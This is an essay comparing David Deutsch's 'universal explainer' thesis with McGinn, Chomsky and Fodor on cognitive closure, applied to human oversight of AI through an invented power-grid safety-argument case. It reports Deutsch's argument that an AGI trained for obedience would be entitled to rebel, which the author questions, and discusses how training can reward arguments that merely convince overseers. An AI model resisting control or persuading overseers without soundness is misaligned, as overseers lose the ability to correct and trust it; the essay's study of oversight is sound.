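# Universal explainers, cognitive closure and the prospects for human oversight of AI

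## What does it mean to say that people can or cannot understand something?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether some truths are beyond human understanding. The physicist David Deutsch thinks people can understand anything that can be explained, and he calls them "universal explainers". The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks some truths are beyond us, which he calls "cognitive closure". The disagreement had little practical importance for most of its history, but it matters more now because laws and company policies make people responsible for overseeing AI systems. Some of those systems produce arguments that their overseers could not have produced and do not always read. Whether such oversight can work depends partly on what people can understand, and "understand" can refer to several different abilities.

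An invented case helps to separate them. An AI system proposes new control software for a national power grid. The software would set, second by second, how much each power station generates and which lines carry the current, and a bad mistake could black out the country. The AI also supplies a ten-million-step argument that the software is safe. The grid's operator and its regulator have three months to approve or refuse the software. What do they need to be able to do?

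None of them can read the whole argument alone. At ten seconds a step, that would take about 27,800 hours, or roughly fourteen years of full-time work.

### Finding, following, checking and judging by results

Nobody at the operator could have designed the software or found the argument for its safety, which is why they turned to an AI. They may still be able to understand the argument, because an explanation can be very hard to find but easy to follow. The fault behind a real grid failure is an example. In August 2003 a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. One direct cause was that an alarm system in an Ohio control room had failed with no sign that anything was wrong. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), a team from the utility, a consultancy and the manufacturer, GE Energy, searched about a million lines of code and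 took about eight weeks to find the fault. The explanation fits in a sentence: two processes gained permission to write to the same data at the same moment, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

Following an argument means grasping why its conclusion holds, while checking it means finding out whether the conclusion holds, with or without that grasp. People tend to confuse the two, which was understandable when human reading was the only way to confirm a mathematical result. Understanding then came as a by-product of checking, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) observes. Now programs called proof assistants, of which Lean is the best known, can test every step of a proof against fixed rules. If the AI wrote its grid argument in Lean's language, a computer could check all ten million steps, and the engineers would learn that the conclusion follows from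 the premises without learning why. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* gives a much smaller example, in which AlphaGeometry, an AI system for geometry, solved an Olympiad problem in more than a hundred steps. Its makers called many of those steps "extremely tedious to a human reader".

In mathematics, people can already have a proof without understanding it. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, warns that mathematicians may soon have a verified proof of a major result that no one understands well enough to explain. He also describes a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős, which holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number of these, no expert has volunteered to check them, and several of the people who submitted proofs have said that they are not qualified to do so.

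Even if nobody follows a machine-checked proof, somebody should still understand the statement it proves. The check certifies a formal statement, but *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) points out that it does not rule out errors in translating what people meant into that statement. In the grid case, somebody has to write down what "safe" means. In 2003, three high-voltage lines went out of service because they sagged into trees that the utility had failed to trim. A proof about a model of the grid that left out trees could be flawless and still miss this danger.

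The opposite failure, following an argument without checking it, is at least as easy. An engineer might read a twenty-page summary, understand the design well, and never learn that one step in the middle of the full argument is false. Good writing can make this worse. Tao thinks that AI-written proofs can be too slick, presenting hard and routine steps as equally easy, so that readers can't tell where to slow down. Mathematicians can tolerate some errors of this kind. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable, and they give examples of incorrect proofs that were exceptionally fruitful. But a grid operator needs the conclusion to be right, and would like the argument to have a property that Weatherall and Wolfson take from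 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, "transferability", which means that an expert becomes convinced of the conclusion just by considering each of the steps. One careful reading of a transferable argument is enough to both follow and check it, but an argument with ten million steps is too long to read carefully.

Checking a random sample works where the requirements are few, or where a flaw shows up in many places at once. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, describe a conference organiser who has to decide whether an AI's timetable is free of conflicts. The timetable must meet J requirements. If the organiser tests one at random, a faulty timetable fails with probability at least 1/J, however cleverly the AI answers, and further tests raise the odds of catching it. They call this "verifiability without transparency", since the organiser needs no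 access to the workings of the AI. If exactly one of the grid engineers' ten million steps is false, a single random check has a one in ten million chance of finding it, and they would have to check 9.5 million different steps for a 95 per cent chance.

The engineers' remaining option is to put the argument aside and judge the software by its results alone, running it on a simulated grid or in a small region. Most people come to trust most machines this way, and such results are good evidence, but the 2003 fault shows their limits. GE Energy told The Register that its system had logged more than three million hours of operation without triggering the bug. If a fault strikes at a constant rate, three million hours without a failure put that rate below about one in a million hours, with 95 per cent confidence. But more than a hundred utilities used the system, and a hundred copies running continuously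 log 876,000 hours a year, so the record was compatible with nearly one failure a year among them. The fault also did not strike at a constant rate. It needed an unusual combination of events and alarms within a window of milliseconds, which is more likely when a grid is in trouble.

### Who can, and by when

Any claim about what people "can" understand also depends on which people, with what help, and how long they have.

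An engineer with no help, not even a notebook, could not follow the argument in fourteen years of reading, because they would forget the early steps long before they reached the late ones. It is doubtful that they could ever follow it as a whole. With a computer and a proof assistant, the same engineer might check the argument quickly but would still take a long time to follow it. A hundred engineers reading 100,000 steps each could together follow every step in about seven weeks, well within the deadline, but none of them would have followed the whole argument.

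In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) count a team as understanding its research even if no member understands all of it. They propose that AI companies submit to a kind of oral examination, in which the staff responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without help from an AI. Every key aspect must be understood by at least one responsible human, since no one on a team can be expected to answer for everything. That seems fair for work that divides cleanly, but a flaw that arises only from the combination of an early step and a late one may be outside what any one person understands.

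An aided mind is a person together with writing, mathematics, instruments, computers and other people. Much of the argument about human limits is about whether the limits of an unaided mind also apply to an aided one. Whether people can understand something also depends on how much time they have. A lone engineer or a whole community might be able to understand something eventually, but not by the end of March.

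Deutsch claims that people can understand anything that any being could explain, given whatever aids they need and as long as it takes. In a passage of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, reproduced in the online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, he allows people computers as well as pencil and paper, and quotes Einstein: "My pencil and I are more clever than I." He does not claim that they will understand it soon. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he grants that people could not solve some problems within the age of the universe, such as the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

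McGinn claims that the human type of mind can never form the concepts that some true theories need, including the theory of how the brain gives rise to consciousness. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, he attaches this closure to a type of mind rather than to a person, so neither a community of human minds nor a future genius could overcome it. He allows that a mind might sense a problem and be permanently unable to formulate its solution. His definition refers to the "concept-forming procedures" at a mind's disposal and does not mention computers, so he may or may not agree with Deutsch about whether understanding something with the help of tools counts. It is also debatable whether he means that people cannot find such a theory or that they could not follow it if they had it. Vlerick and Boudry draw a similar distinction in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*,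 between having no access to a true theory and having the theory but being psychologically unable to grasp it.

Neither claim settles whether the grid operator's engineers can understand the safety argument for the control software in the three months they have. If Deutsch is right, they could understand it eventually, but that may take longer than three months. If McGinn is right, there are some theories they can never understand, but it does not follow that this argument is one of them.

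### What oversight asks of people

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. They may be operators who correct a single output, developers who watch performance over weeks and retrain the system, or compliance officers who enforce the rules. To intervene, people need enough understanding to recognise that action is needed and enough control to carry it out.

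European law takes a similar view. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk, so the article would probably cover the grid software if it were itself an AI system in that role. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which the rules for this category apply. The article does not require anyone to follow a system's reasoning step by step. But a stop button is of little use to people who do not know that anything is wrong. The Ohio operators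 in 2003 had control of their part of the grid, but they trusted their silent alarms and discounted the phone calls that warned them of trouble.

People oversee advanced AI by evaluating its outputs, as the engineers must evaluate the proposed software, as well as by watching it work. They also score a model's answers during training, which strengthens whatever scored well, and audit the system by testing it and examining its internal workings to learn how it is likely to behave when nobody is scoring it. A mistake in evaluation may let one bad design through, whereas a mistake in training feedback can shape everything the system does afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) warns that the risk of rewarding behaviour that only appears desirable grows as tasks become more complex and oversight less reliable. For example, if engineers scored thousands of safety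 arguments by how convincing they found them, they would train the system to produce arguments that convince engineers, whether or not those arguments were sound.

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising or evaluating a system more capable than the overseer. Bodkin and colleagues quote two definitions of it. Dario Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on how to train a system with limited human attention, while Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says that supervision does not scale easily when an AI agent works faster than a person can review, or outside the reviewer's field.

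A large gap in ability between the overseers and the system impairs each of the four acts. The overseers cannot find their own answer and compare it with the system's. They may lack the concepts to follow its answer, and they may not know which parts most need checking. Results may arrive too late, or look fine until something goes badly wrong. The system may also be better than the overseers at predicting what they will accept.

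AI may produce more work than people have time to understand before it produces work that is too difficult for them to understand. Bodkin and colleagues expect this, and they have some evidence from AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's research and development work, on a scale where "leading" means that a human supervises and approves the outputs. The definition does not require the human to understand them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

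Bodkin and colleagues consider approval without comprehension meaningless. Zhang and colleagues prove that a reviewer who never sees how the AI reached its claims can still keep the probability of ever accepting a false one below a level chosen in advance. Their theorem assumes that each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim and that the reviewer's own error rate has a known limit. But somebody has to understand the task well enough to supply those two numbers. This is easy for a conference timetable, but for the grid software, working out how often a dangerous design would slip past a given check might be most of the work.

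## Why does David Deutsch think people can understand anything that can be explained?

Deutsch founded the field of quantum computation, and his belief that people can understand anything that can be explained comes largely from the theory of computers. He argued for this view in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and has defended it since in essays and interviews.

### Universal computers and good explanations

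Early calculating machines each did one kind of job. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a machine that could do the job of any other. It reads and writes symbols on a tape, one at a time, according to a short table of rules. If the tape holds a description of another machine, Turing's machine can imitate that machine step by step. Computer scientists call such a machine universal because it can do a new task with a new program, without a new kind of hardware. The hardware can be very simple. Engineers could build a modern processor from copies of one component, which outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise.

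Deutsch thinks the brain has exactly this power. In a 2025 conversation on the Sana podcast *Strange Loop*, he pointed out that a person can imitate a universal Turing machine by mental arithmetic, so the brain must be at least as powerful as one. He thinks it is no more powerful because brains are physical objects, and a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate anything that physical objects do, in as much detail as anyone likes. He makes this claim about physical objects in *Creative Blocks* (2012), an essay that appears in abridged form on the Oxford Martin School's website. The full essay, quoted in the online post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, says that the claim was a guess until he proved it in the 1980s using the quantum theory of computation. Some people suspect that brains exploit unknown physics beyond quantum theory, which might undermine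 the result, but Deutsch and most of his colleagues in the field find that implausible.

His claim also depends on what counts as an explanation. For Deutsch, an explanation is an account of what exists and how it brings about the things we see, and a good explanation is "hard to vary", meaning that nobody can change its details without spoiling it. His main example in *The Beginning of Infinity* is the cause of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves each year while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. A storyteller could replace the grief with anger, or Demeter with another god, and the myth would account for winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere gets more direct sunlight for half the year. Without the tilt, the explanation fails. It also implies that Australia has summer while Greece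 has winter, and nobody can drop that implication and keep the rest. By this standard, neither an accurate forecast nor a list of test results is an explanation.

### The argument

The book, the essays and the interview with Patel together contain an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. A human brain is a universal computer. With enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run.
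2. The only limits that hardware places on what a brain can compute are therefore speed and memory.
3. People can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. If another being has a special organ for some kind of thought, that organ is itself a computer, which exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the being's brain. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job in a person.
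5. All thinking beings create explanations in the same way, by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and people already do this.
6. So no being can reach an explanation that people could not also reach.

Deutsch tells Patel that his case has two halves, one about hardware and one about software, but the software half is mostly about hardware too. The premise about guessing and criticism comes from *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019), where he takes it from the philosopher Karl Popper.

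The book also argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. This is the point of Einstein's remark about his pencil. Critics who think people lack something else are proposing a part of reality that only superhuman beings can explain, and Deutsch sees no difference between this and believing in the supernatural. On *Strange Loop* he compared it to believing that people can never reach the top of Mount Olympus because gods live there.

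### What Deutsch does not claim

Deutsch's conclusion is about how people compare with other possible beings, so a truth that no being could explain would not refute it. He also holds the more ambitious view that all interesting problems are soluble, but a person could accept the conclusion and reject that view.

Deutsch doesn't claim that people can compute every answer. He mentions to Patel the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible trips, and a computer that measured a billion of them every second would need about ten thousand times the age of the universe to finish. Clever methods avoid most of this work for 30 cities, but no known method is fast for every large map. Deutsch can accept this limit because people understand what makes one route shorter than another, even when they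 can't find the shortest.

He says something similar about a law of nature that contained an undecidable function, meaning one that no procedure can work out in every case. An example is the function f(x) that equals 1 if computer program number x eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Deutsch tells Patel that physicists would simply write f(x) into the law. They could not always calculate its value, so they could not make some predictions, but they could still understand its properties and therefore the law. This seems right, but it is a large concession, because people could understand every law of nature and still be unable to say what the laws imply in a particular case, which is usually what an engineer wants to know.

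He also doesn't think progress is inevitable. He says on *Strange Loop* that, because people are general-purpose explainers, there is no limit to the size of the errors they can make, including destroying their own culture.

### Is running a program the same as understanding?

I think the least secure step is the one from being able to run any program to being able to understand any explanation. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man doesn't understand Chinese, whether or not the whole room does. Similarly, if engineers emulated an alien who understood some theory, their computer would be running a mind that understood the theory, but the engineers still wouldn't understand it.

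Deutsch's view of what a person is makes this problem worse. In the Oxford Martin School version of *Creative Blocks*, he says that a person is the running program, not the computer. If so, the brain's universality shows that a brain could, in principle, run a mind that understands a given explanation, but not that the mind it already runs could come to understand it.

Deutsch has also described a small case of the gap himself. Grover's algorithm lets a quantum computer search an unsorted list of N items in roughly √N steps. He said on *Strange Loop* that he can work through it line by line and prove that it works, but has no intuition of why. This is probably not a permanent barrier, since textbooks offer a geometrical picture in which each step rotates the quantum state a little closer to the answer. But it shows that even one of the world's leading experts on a subject can work through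 every step of a correct argument and still feel that they are missing the point.

Deutsch's best reply would be that understanding something always means building your own version of it, rather than running someone else's program. He rejects what Popper called the "bucket theory" of the mind, in which a teacher pours knowledge into a pupil. Learners have to guess what the teacher means and correct their guesses, which is why everybody has a slightly different version of their native language. To understand the alien's theory, a person would have to guess and correct in the same way.

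That is a more plausible account of learning than emulation, but it means that the theory of computation no longer supports most of the argument. The claim now depends on whether people can arrive at every explanation by guessing and criticism, and Deutsch gives much less support for that. Turing could prove what his machine could do because he had written down its rules, but nobody has written down the rules for creating explanations. Deutsch himself says that this is the one kind of program "that we don't understand even in principle". It is hard to see how he can be so confident about which explanations such a program could create.

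### Finite memory and extra hardware

Turing's machine has an endless tape, but no brain or computer, including one running an AI, has endless memory, so strictly speaking none of them is universal. Deutsch replies to Patel that we should distinguish limits of time and memory from limits on the kinds of things a machine can compute. A laptop that runs out of memory doesn't need a fundamentally different processor. Even if the universe contains only a limited amount of computation, Deutsch says, people would still be free to decide what to use it for.

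He also thinks people already have plenty of memory. He guesses that someone could in principle install a human mind in an ape's brain, which has far less memory, because people use only part of theirs at any moment. During the interview, for example, he didn't need his knowledge of how to play the piano. Still, the memory and tools people have at a given time limit which theories they can hold in mind, since someone who stores a million symbols in a notebook still has to see how they fit together.

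If understanding a theory required new hardware in the brain, would it still be a human being who understood it? Deutsch gives the example of a person born without the part of the brain needed for love. He says that person could feel love if a device did that part's job. Most people would probably agree that this was still the same person, but they might be less sure about someone who needed an implant to think an alien's thoughts.

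In *Creative Blocks*, Deutsch defines people by their ability to create explanations, and says that defining them by how much carbon they contain would be racist. This is consistent, but it makes "people can understand anything" a claim about a group that includes artificial minds and heavily rebuilt humans. The claim therefore doesn't guarantee that engineers deciding whether to approve new software for a power grid can understand it with the brains they were born with and the tools they can get by the deadline.

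### Do some people, or some beings, have a wider range than others?

Patel objects that people already seem to differ in what they can understand. He cites a survey that placed 21 to 24 per cent of Americans at the lowest level of literacy, where they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asks whether these people could learn quantum computing.

Deutsch says everyone can understand anything that can be explained, except people with brain damage severe enough to need repair. For everyone else, he thinks the obstacle must be software, meaning their ideas, interests and culture. He gives the example of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Some of Deutsch's own relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak, because they had to migrate. He adds that software can be genetic and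 still be changeable.

Patel answers that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggests that the cause might be something researchers have not measured, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half in response to a trait they don't consciously notice. This is a poor explanation by his own standard, because almost any unnoticed trait, at almost any age, would explain the correlation equally well. But he doesn't need it for his main argument, since inherited differences between brains could be large and still be differences only in speed and memory, which tools can extend. The twin example is a bigger problem for the idea that people *will* understand things, because on Deutsch's account that depends on wanting to and having the right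 background as well as on ability.

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that some things may be beyond human understanding. As Deutsch describes Rees's view, apes cannot understand quantum mechanics, and extraterrestrials might likewise understand something beyond it that we never could, because their hardware suits concepts that ours does not. Deutsch replies that a device could do whatever their hardware does.

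He also rejects the argument that, because humans understand things apes cannot, other minds could understand things humans cannot. He thinks apes copy useful behaviour without knowing what it is for, so they do not create explanations at all. On this view, the ability to create explanations is the only threshold, and humans have already crossed it.

Patel tests this with the example of a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle to open the door, without having seen anyone do it that way. If this is a limited form of creativity, then human creativity might be limited too. Deutsch says that the cat is running a sophisticated program from its genes, as a wolf does when it dodges trees it has never seen while chasing a rabbit. He says an animal can act out a more complicated story than people tell around a campfire, but it can't tell one. He may be right about cats, but one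 could give the same reply about almost any clever thing an animal does, so it does little to show that creativity is all or nothing. A theory of how creativity works might settle this, and Deutsch agrees that nobody has one.

### Could anything prove him wrong?

When Patel asks what could falsify the view that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch says that no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory. He defends it by arguing that claims about limits are usually bad explanations. Anyone can say that something is forever beyond us, just as anyone can say that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago and is reciting a script. He thinks that people who claim something is impossible should explain why. Mathematicians have done this for undecidable propositions by proving that those limits exist.

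This is a good reason to ignore unexplained limits, but not to conclude that there are no limits. Someone could still answer Deutsch by explaining why a mind like ours would have them, as McGinn, Chomsky and Fodor each try to do. Deutsch also asks his opponents for an explanation when he can't yet explain human creativity himself.

### What Deutsch infers about AI

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine that could do every kind of thinking people can. Deutsch believes an AGI is possible and would be a person, with the same range of understanding as any other person. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he calls it a fallacy that ever better hardware would make AGIs uniquely dangerous, since the same technology will speed up human thought. He says much the same about the fear that people would be to AGIs as insects are to people.

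He also opposes designing such minds to be obedient. He thinks that an AGI would have to be free to consider any idea and choose its own goals, and that nobody could prove in advance which thoughts it would never have. In his view, training it with rewards and punishments would be "poison" to its creativity, and it would be entitled to rebel, like any slave. He grants that AGIs could be as dangerous as humans. He would raise them like children, with full human rights and membership of an open society, and let the courts deal with criminals, for instance through fines that reduce their access to physical resources. He still held this view in 2025, when he said on *Strange Loop* that treating an AGI as a slave would be "a catastrophic mistake".

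Two parts of this seem doubtful to me. First, two beings can have the same range of possible thoughts but different values, and a machine might not take on its culture's values as readily as most children do. Second, people can limit what a mind does without limiting what it thinks. A separate and much simpler program could block dangerous commands to a power station, whatever the AGI was thinking. Deutsch accepts laws for humans, so he might accept this kind of limit too.

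Deutsch thinks none of this applies to current models. In 2019 he wrote that directing an AI's processing more narrowly does it no harm. In 2025 he said that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let him write perhaps twice as fast. He said they are going in "a great direction", but one that is "almost the opposite" of AGI. The sign of progress towards AGI, he said, would be a theory of how general intelligence works, rather than anything a machine did.

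That is hard to reconcile with something else he said that year. According to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, he met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch said this would convince him. So a performance could count if the machine had its own reasons for attempting it. His view of current models does not seem to have softened since. The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists a discussion with him on 30 July 2026 called "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence".

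AI has done much that Deutsch's earlier writing gave little reason to expect. In 2012 he wrote that the field of AGI had made no progress in six decades, and in 2019 that programmers would have to stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it if they wanted to create an AGI. Developers kept doing this, and OpenAI has since reported that one of its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, although many mathematicians have criticised the claim. Collins argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that computers can make discoveries in "closed" domains with fixed rules, even ones that humans could not make, but that real science needs a community that invents new language for unforeseen problems. Deutsch could likewise say that mathematics resembles chess, because someone else has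 already chosen the problem and the standard of success. This is harder to say about Anthropic's research and development, some of which Claude already leads under human supervision.

A system can be dangerous without creating explanations, as the alarm software that failed before the 2003 blackout was. Some people who accept Deutsch's thesis still conclude that worries about AI safety are confused. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends this conclusion by arguing that language models only remix what exists and do not create explanations.

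If Deutsch is right about current models, his thesis is also less helpful to the people who oversee them. According to the thesis, people can understand any explanation that another being has. A model that reaches correct results without explanations has none for its overseers to understand, so they would have to create one themselves, and Deutsch makes no promise about how long that would take.

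## Why do McGinn, Chomsky and Fodor think some truths are beyond the human mind?

Deutsch thinks that anyone who says people can never understand something should explain why. McGinn, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor each try to explain this without appealing to the supernatural. They think the human mind has a particular structure, as a hand or an eye does, and that a structure that makes some thoughts easy probably makes others impossible.

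### What McGinn means by closure

In 1989 McGinn defined a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, even though electrons are real. McGinn sees no reason why people should be able to grasp everything real either.

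Vlerick and Boudry find three conditions in this definition. The obstacle has to lie in the mind, so regions of the universe too distant for anyone to observe don't count. The obstacle has to hold in principle, not just because people lack time or money. It also has to be complete, so that people cannot produce a true theory of the thing at all.

McGinn also distinguishes relative from absolute closure. A problem is relatively closed if some minds can solve it and others can't, as with arithmetic, which people can do and armadillos can't. It is absolutely closed if no possible mind can solve it. Deutsch's main claim is that no other possible being can understand more than people can, so only relative closure would contradict it. McGinn thinks consciousness is closed to us but leaves open which kind of closure applies, and says he would not be surprised if it were absolute.

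McGinn's general argument is that rats lack concepts that monkeys have, and monkeys lack concepts that people have. The human brain is a biological organ too, so it would be odd if it were the first to have no such gaps. In *Brain Specialization and Cognitive Closure*, McGinn adds an evolutionary reason: organisms cannot waste resources, so a brain that could answer any conceivable question would make as little sense as a heart that could pump up tyres. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because an ability that evolved for one purpose can turn out to have many others. People can do number theory, for example, though evolution did not prepare them for it.

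The comparison with animals is also incomplete, because monkeys don't seem to wonder about electrons, so McGinn imagines a mind that does wonder about things it can't understand. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that all our ideas are copies of what we have perceived. McGinn thinks this is false of people but could be true of some other mind, which he calls a "Humean mind". A creature with such a mind could heat a sealed container of gas, notice that the pressure always rises with the temperature, and ask why. The pressure rises because the gas consists of molecules, which hit the walls harder when the gas is hotter. But the creature can't form the concept of something it can't perceive, so it could never explain this ordinary fact about gases.

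This mind has to be more limited than the one Hume described. Hume allowed that we can enlarge, shrink and recombine our ideas, and a mind that could shrink its idea of a ball might well arrive at the idea of molecules. Still, the idea of a mind that can state a problem but never solve it isn't obviously incoherent.

### Chomsky, Fodor and Nagel

Chomsky distinguishes "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve even if nobody has yet, from "mysteries", which they are not equipped to solve. He bases this on how children learn language. They learn quickly and from patchy evidence, which Chomsky explains by proposing that they are born with principles that rule out most of the grammars the evidence would fit. The same principles would prevent them from picking up a language that broke those principles. In *Reflections on Language* (1975) he suggests that the same may be true of science,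 and that the faculties that make us good at some intellectual tasks may make us bad at others. He thinks the causes of human behaviour might be one of these mysteries.

However, linguists might slowly work out the grammar of an alien language that no child could learn to speak, so a limit on one human ability does not always limit what people can find out by other means.

Fodor's argument is more general. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he points out that any theory of the mind has to give it some built-in structure, and he finds it hard to see how any such structure could leave every thought within reach. He concludes that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think", and he calls this limitation "epistemic boundedness". People can think infinitely many different thoughts, but that doesn't remove the limitation, just as a machine that prints even numbers forever will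 never print a 3.

Fodor gives a good reason to think that human minds have limits, but he does not show that some other mind would be free of them. A structure can have limits without having more than other structures do. The universal computers in Deutsch's argument have a definite structure, yet they can run any program that another computer can run. None of them can work out in every case whether a program will eventually stop, and neither can any other computer.

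The philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that there may be something beyond those limits. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he defends a strong form of realism, on which what exists doesn't depend on what people can conceive. He points out that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If they lived together and a philosopher among them claimed that nothing could exist beyond what they could conceive, the philosopher would be wrong. We have no better reason to make that claim about ourselves. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the idea of an inconceivable truth makes no sense, but it doesn't show whether any such truths exist.

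### Why consciousness might be closed to us

McGinn needs a further argument to show that a particular problem is closed to the human mind. He assumes that the brain has some natural property, which he calls P, that explains how it produces consciousness. He thinks people could discover P only by examining consciousness through introspection or by studying the brain through the senses.

We can learn what a headache is like through introspection, but not how it depends on the brain. Someone could observe their own headaches for years without learning that their brain contains neurons. McGinn also thinks we can't discover P, the property that explains how the brain gives rise to consciousness, by analysing our ordinary concept of pain, any more than biologists could have discovered how living things arise from matter by reflecting on the word "life".

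The senses have a different limitation. They present things in space, with shapes, sizes and positions. McGinn asks readers to imagine seeing something in the brain that would make clear why the brain is conscious, and predicts that they will fail. Whatever they imagine will be another thing in space, and they will still wonder why any feeling goes with it.

Scientists often infer things they can't perceive, so McGinn has to rule out inference too. He proposes a principle of "homogeneity", that the concepts we introduce to explain our observations are of the same general kind as the things we observed. We arrive at the concept of a molecule, for instance, by thinking of smaller versions of the objects we can see. To explain a physical event in the brain, neuroscientists need only other physical events and properties. They don't have to mention consciousness, so they never need the property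 that explains it.

McGinn does not think P is complicated. Consciousness appeared early in evolution, well before language, and the theory that explains it may be simpler than many theories people already have. He writes that "it is not the size of the problem but its type" that defeats us. In his view, descendants with much larger brains would be just as stuck if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. The grid engineers face a different difficulty with their ten-million-step safety argument, where each step may be easy but there are too many of them. McGinn's view also contradicts Deutsch's premise that people lack only speed and memory.

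McGinn's argument is weakest where it treats the two sources of evidence separately. A researcher can record people's brain activity while asking them what they feel, and then look for a theory that explains the recordings, the reports and the match between them. That theory has to explain consciousness, even if the brain recordings alone could be explained without it. McGinn could reply that the researcher will still have only two sets of concepts with nothing to connect them. But this reply relies on the homogeneity principle, which modern physics makes doubtful. Curved space-time isn't a smaller version of anything we can see, although McGinn might point out that it is at least spatial.

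He has a separate argument about other species. Bats find their way by listening to echoes, and people cannot conceive what this is like for the bat. The philosopher Erhan Demircioglu sets out the argument step by step in *On Understanding a Theory on Conscious Experiences*:

1. To understand a theory, we have to grasp all of its concepts.
2. The theory of how a bat's brain produces these experiences includes the concept of the experiences.
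3. We can grasp that concept only if we can have the experiences ourselves.
4. We can't have them.
5. So we can't understand the theory.

If this is right, people might explain their own consciousness and still have no general theory of consciousness. The philosopher Robert Kirk objected that we can't reasonably expect a theory to give readers the concept of an experience they have never had. Demircioglu replies that McGinn doesn't expect a good theory to do this. McGinn says only that readers who lack the concept won't understand the theory, however good it is.

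That answers Kirk, but the first premise still sets a high standard for understanding. A colour-blind scientist can learn how the eye responds to different wavelengths and predict which colours people will confuse, without knowing what red looks like. Most people would say the scientist understands a good deal about colour vision. McGinn (2021), in *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re*, calls our missing concept of bat experience "an area of local cognitive closure" but allows that we can still refer to the experience. He can therefore write about P without contradicting himself, because we can name something without having any idea what it is.

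In 1993 McGinn added a general conjecture about human thought, that people understand a thing by dividing it into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. He called this "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings", or CALM. He thinks consciousness is not a combination of brain parts in this way. Pavlov (2024), in *Мистерианство на границе философии сознания и когнитивных наук*, gives the example of a red sphere. We can separate the experience of seeing it into an experience of redness and an experience of roundness, but it makes no sense to us to call the image a collection of neurons.

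Pavlov suspects that computer programs are a problem for the conjecture. A program is more than the sum of the electrical events that run it, yet engineers understand programs well enough to write them. But engineers can trace what a program does down to the circuits, which is the kind of understanding CALM describes. A more basic worry is that nobody has shown that CALM is the only way people can understand things.

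### Would an AI have the same limits?

Fodor's and Nagel's arguments don't depend on biology, so they apply to AI as well. An AI has a finite structure, and nothing guarantees that it can represent everything in the world. Chomsky's reasoning also applies, because any system that learns from limited evidence, whether a child or a neural network, has to favour some hypotheses over others. McGinn's evolutionary argument is less relevant, because developers don't face the pressures that shaped human evolution. They do, however, train AI systems for some purposes and not others.

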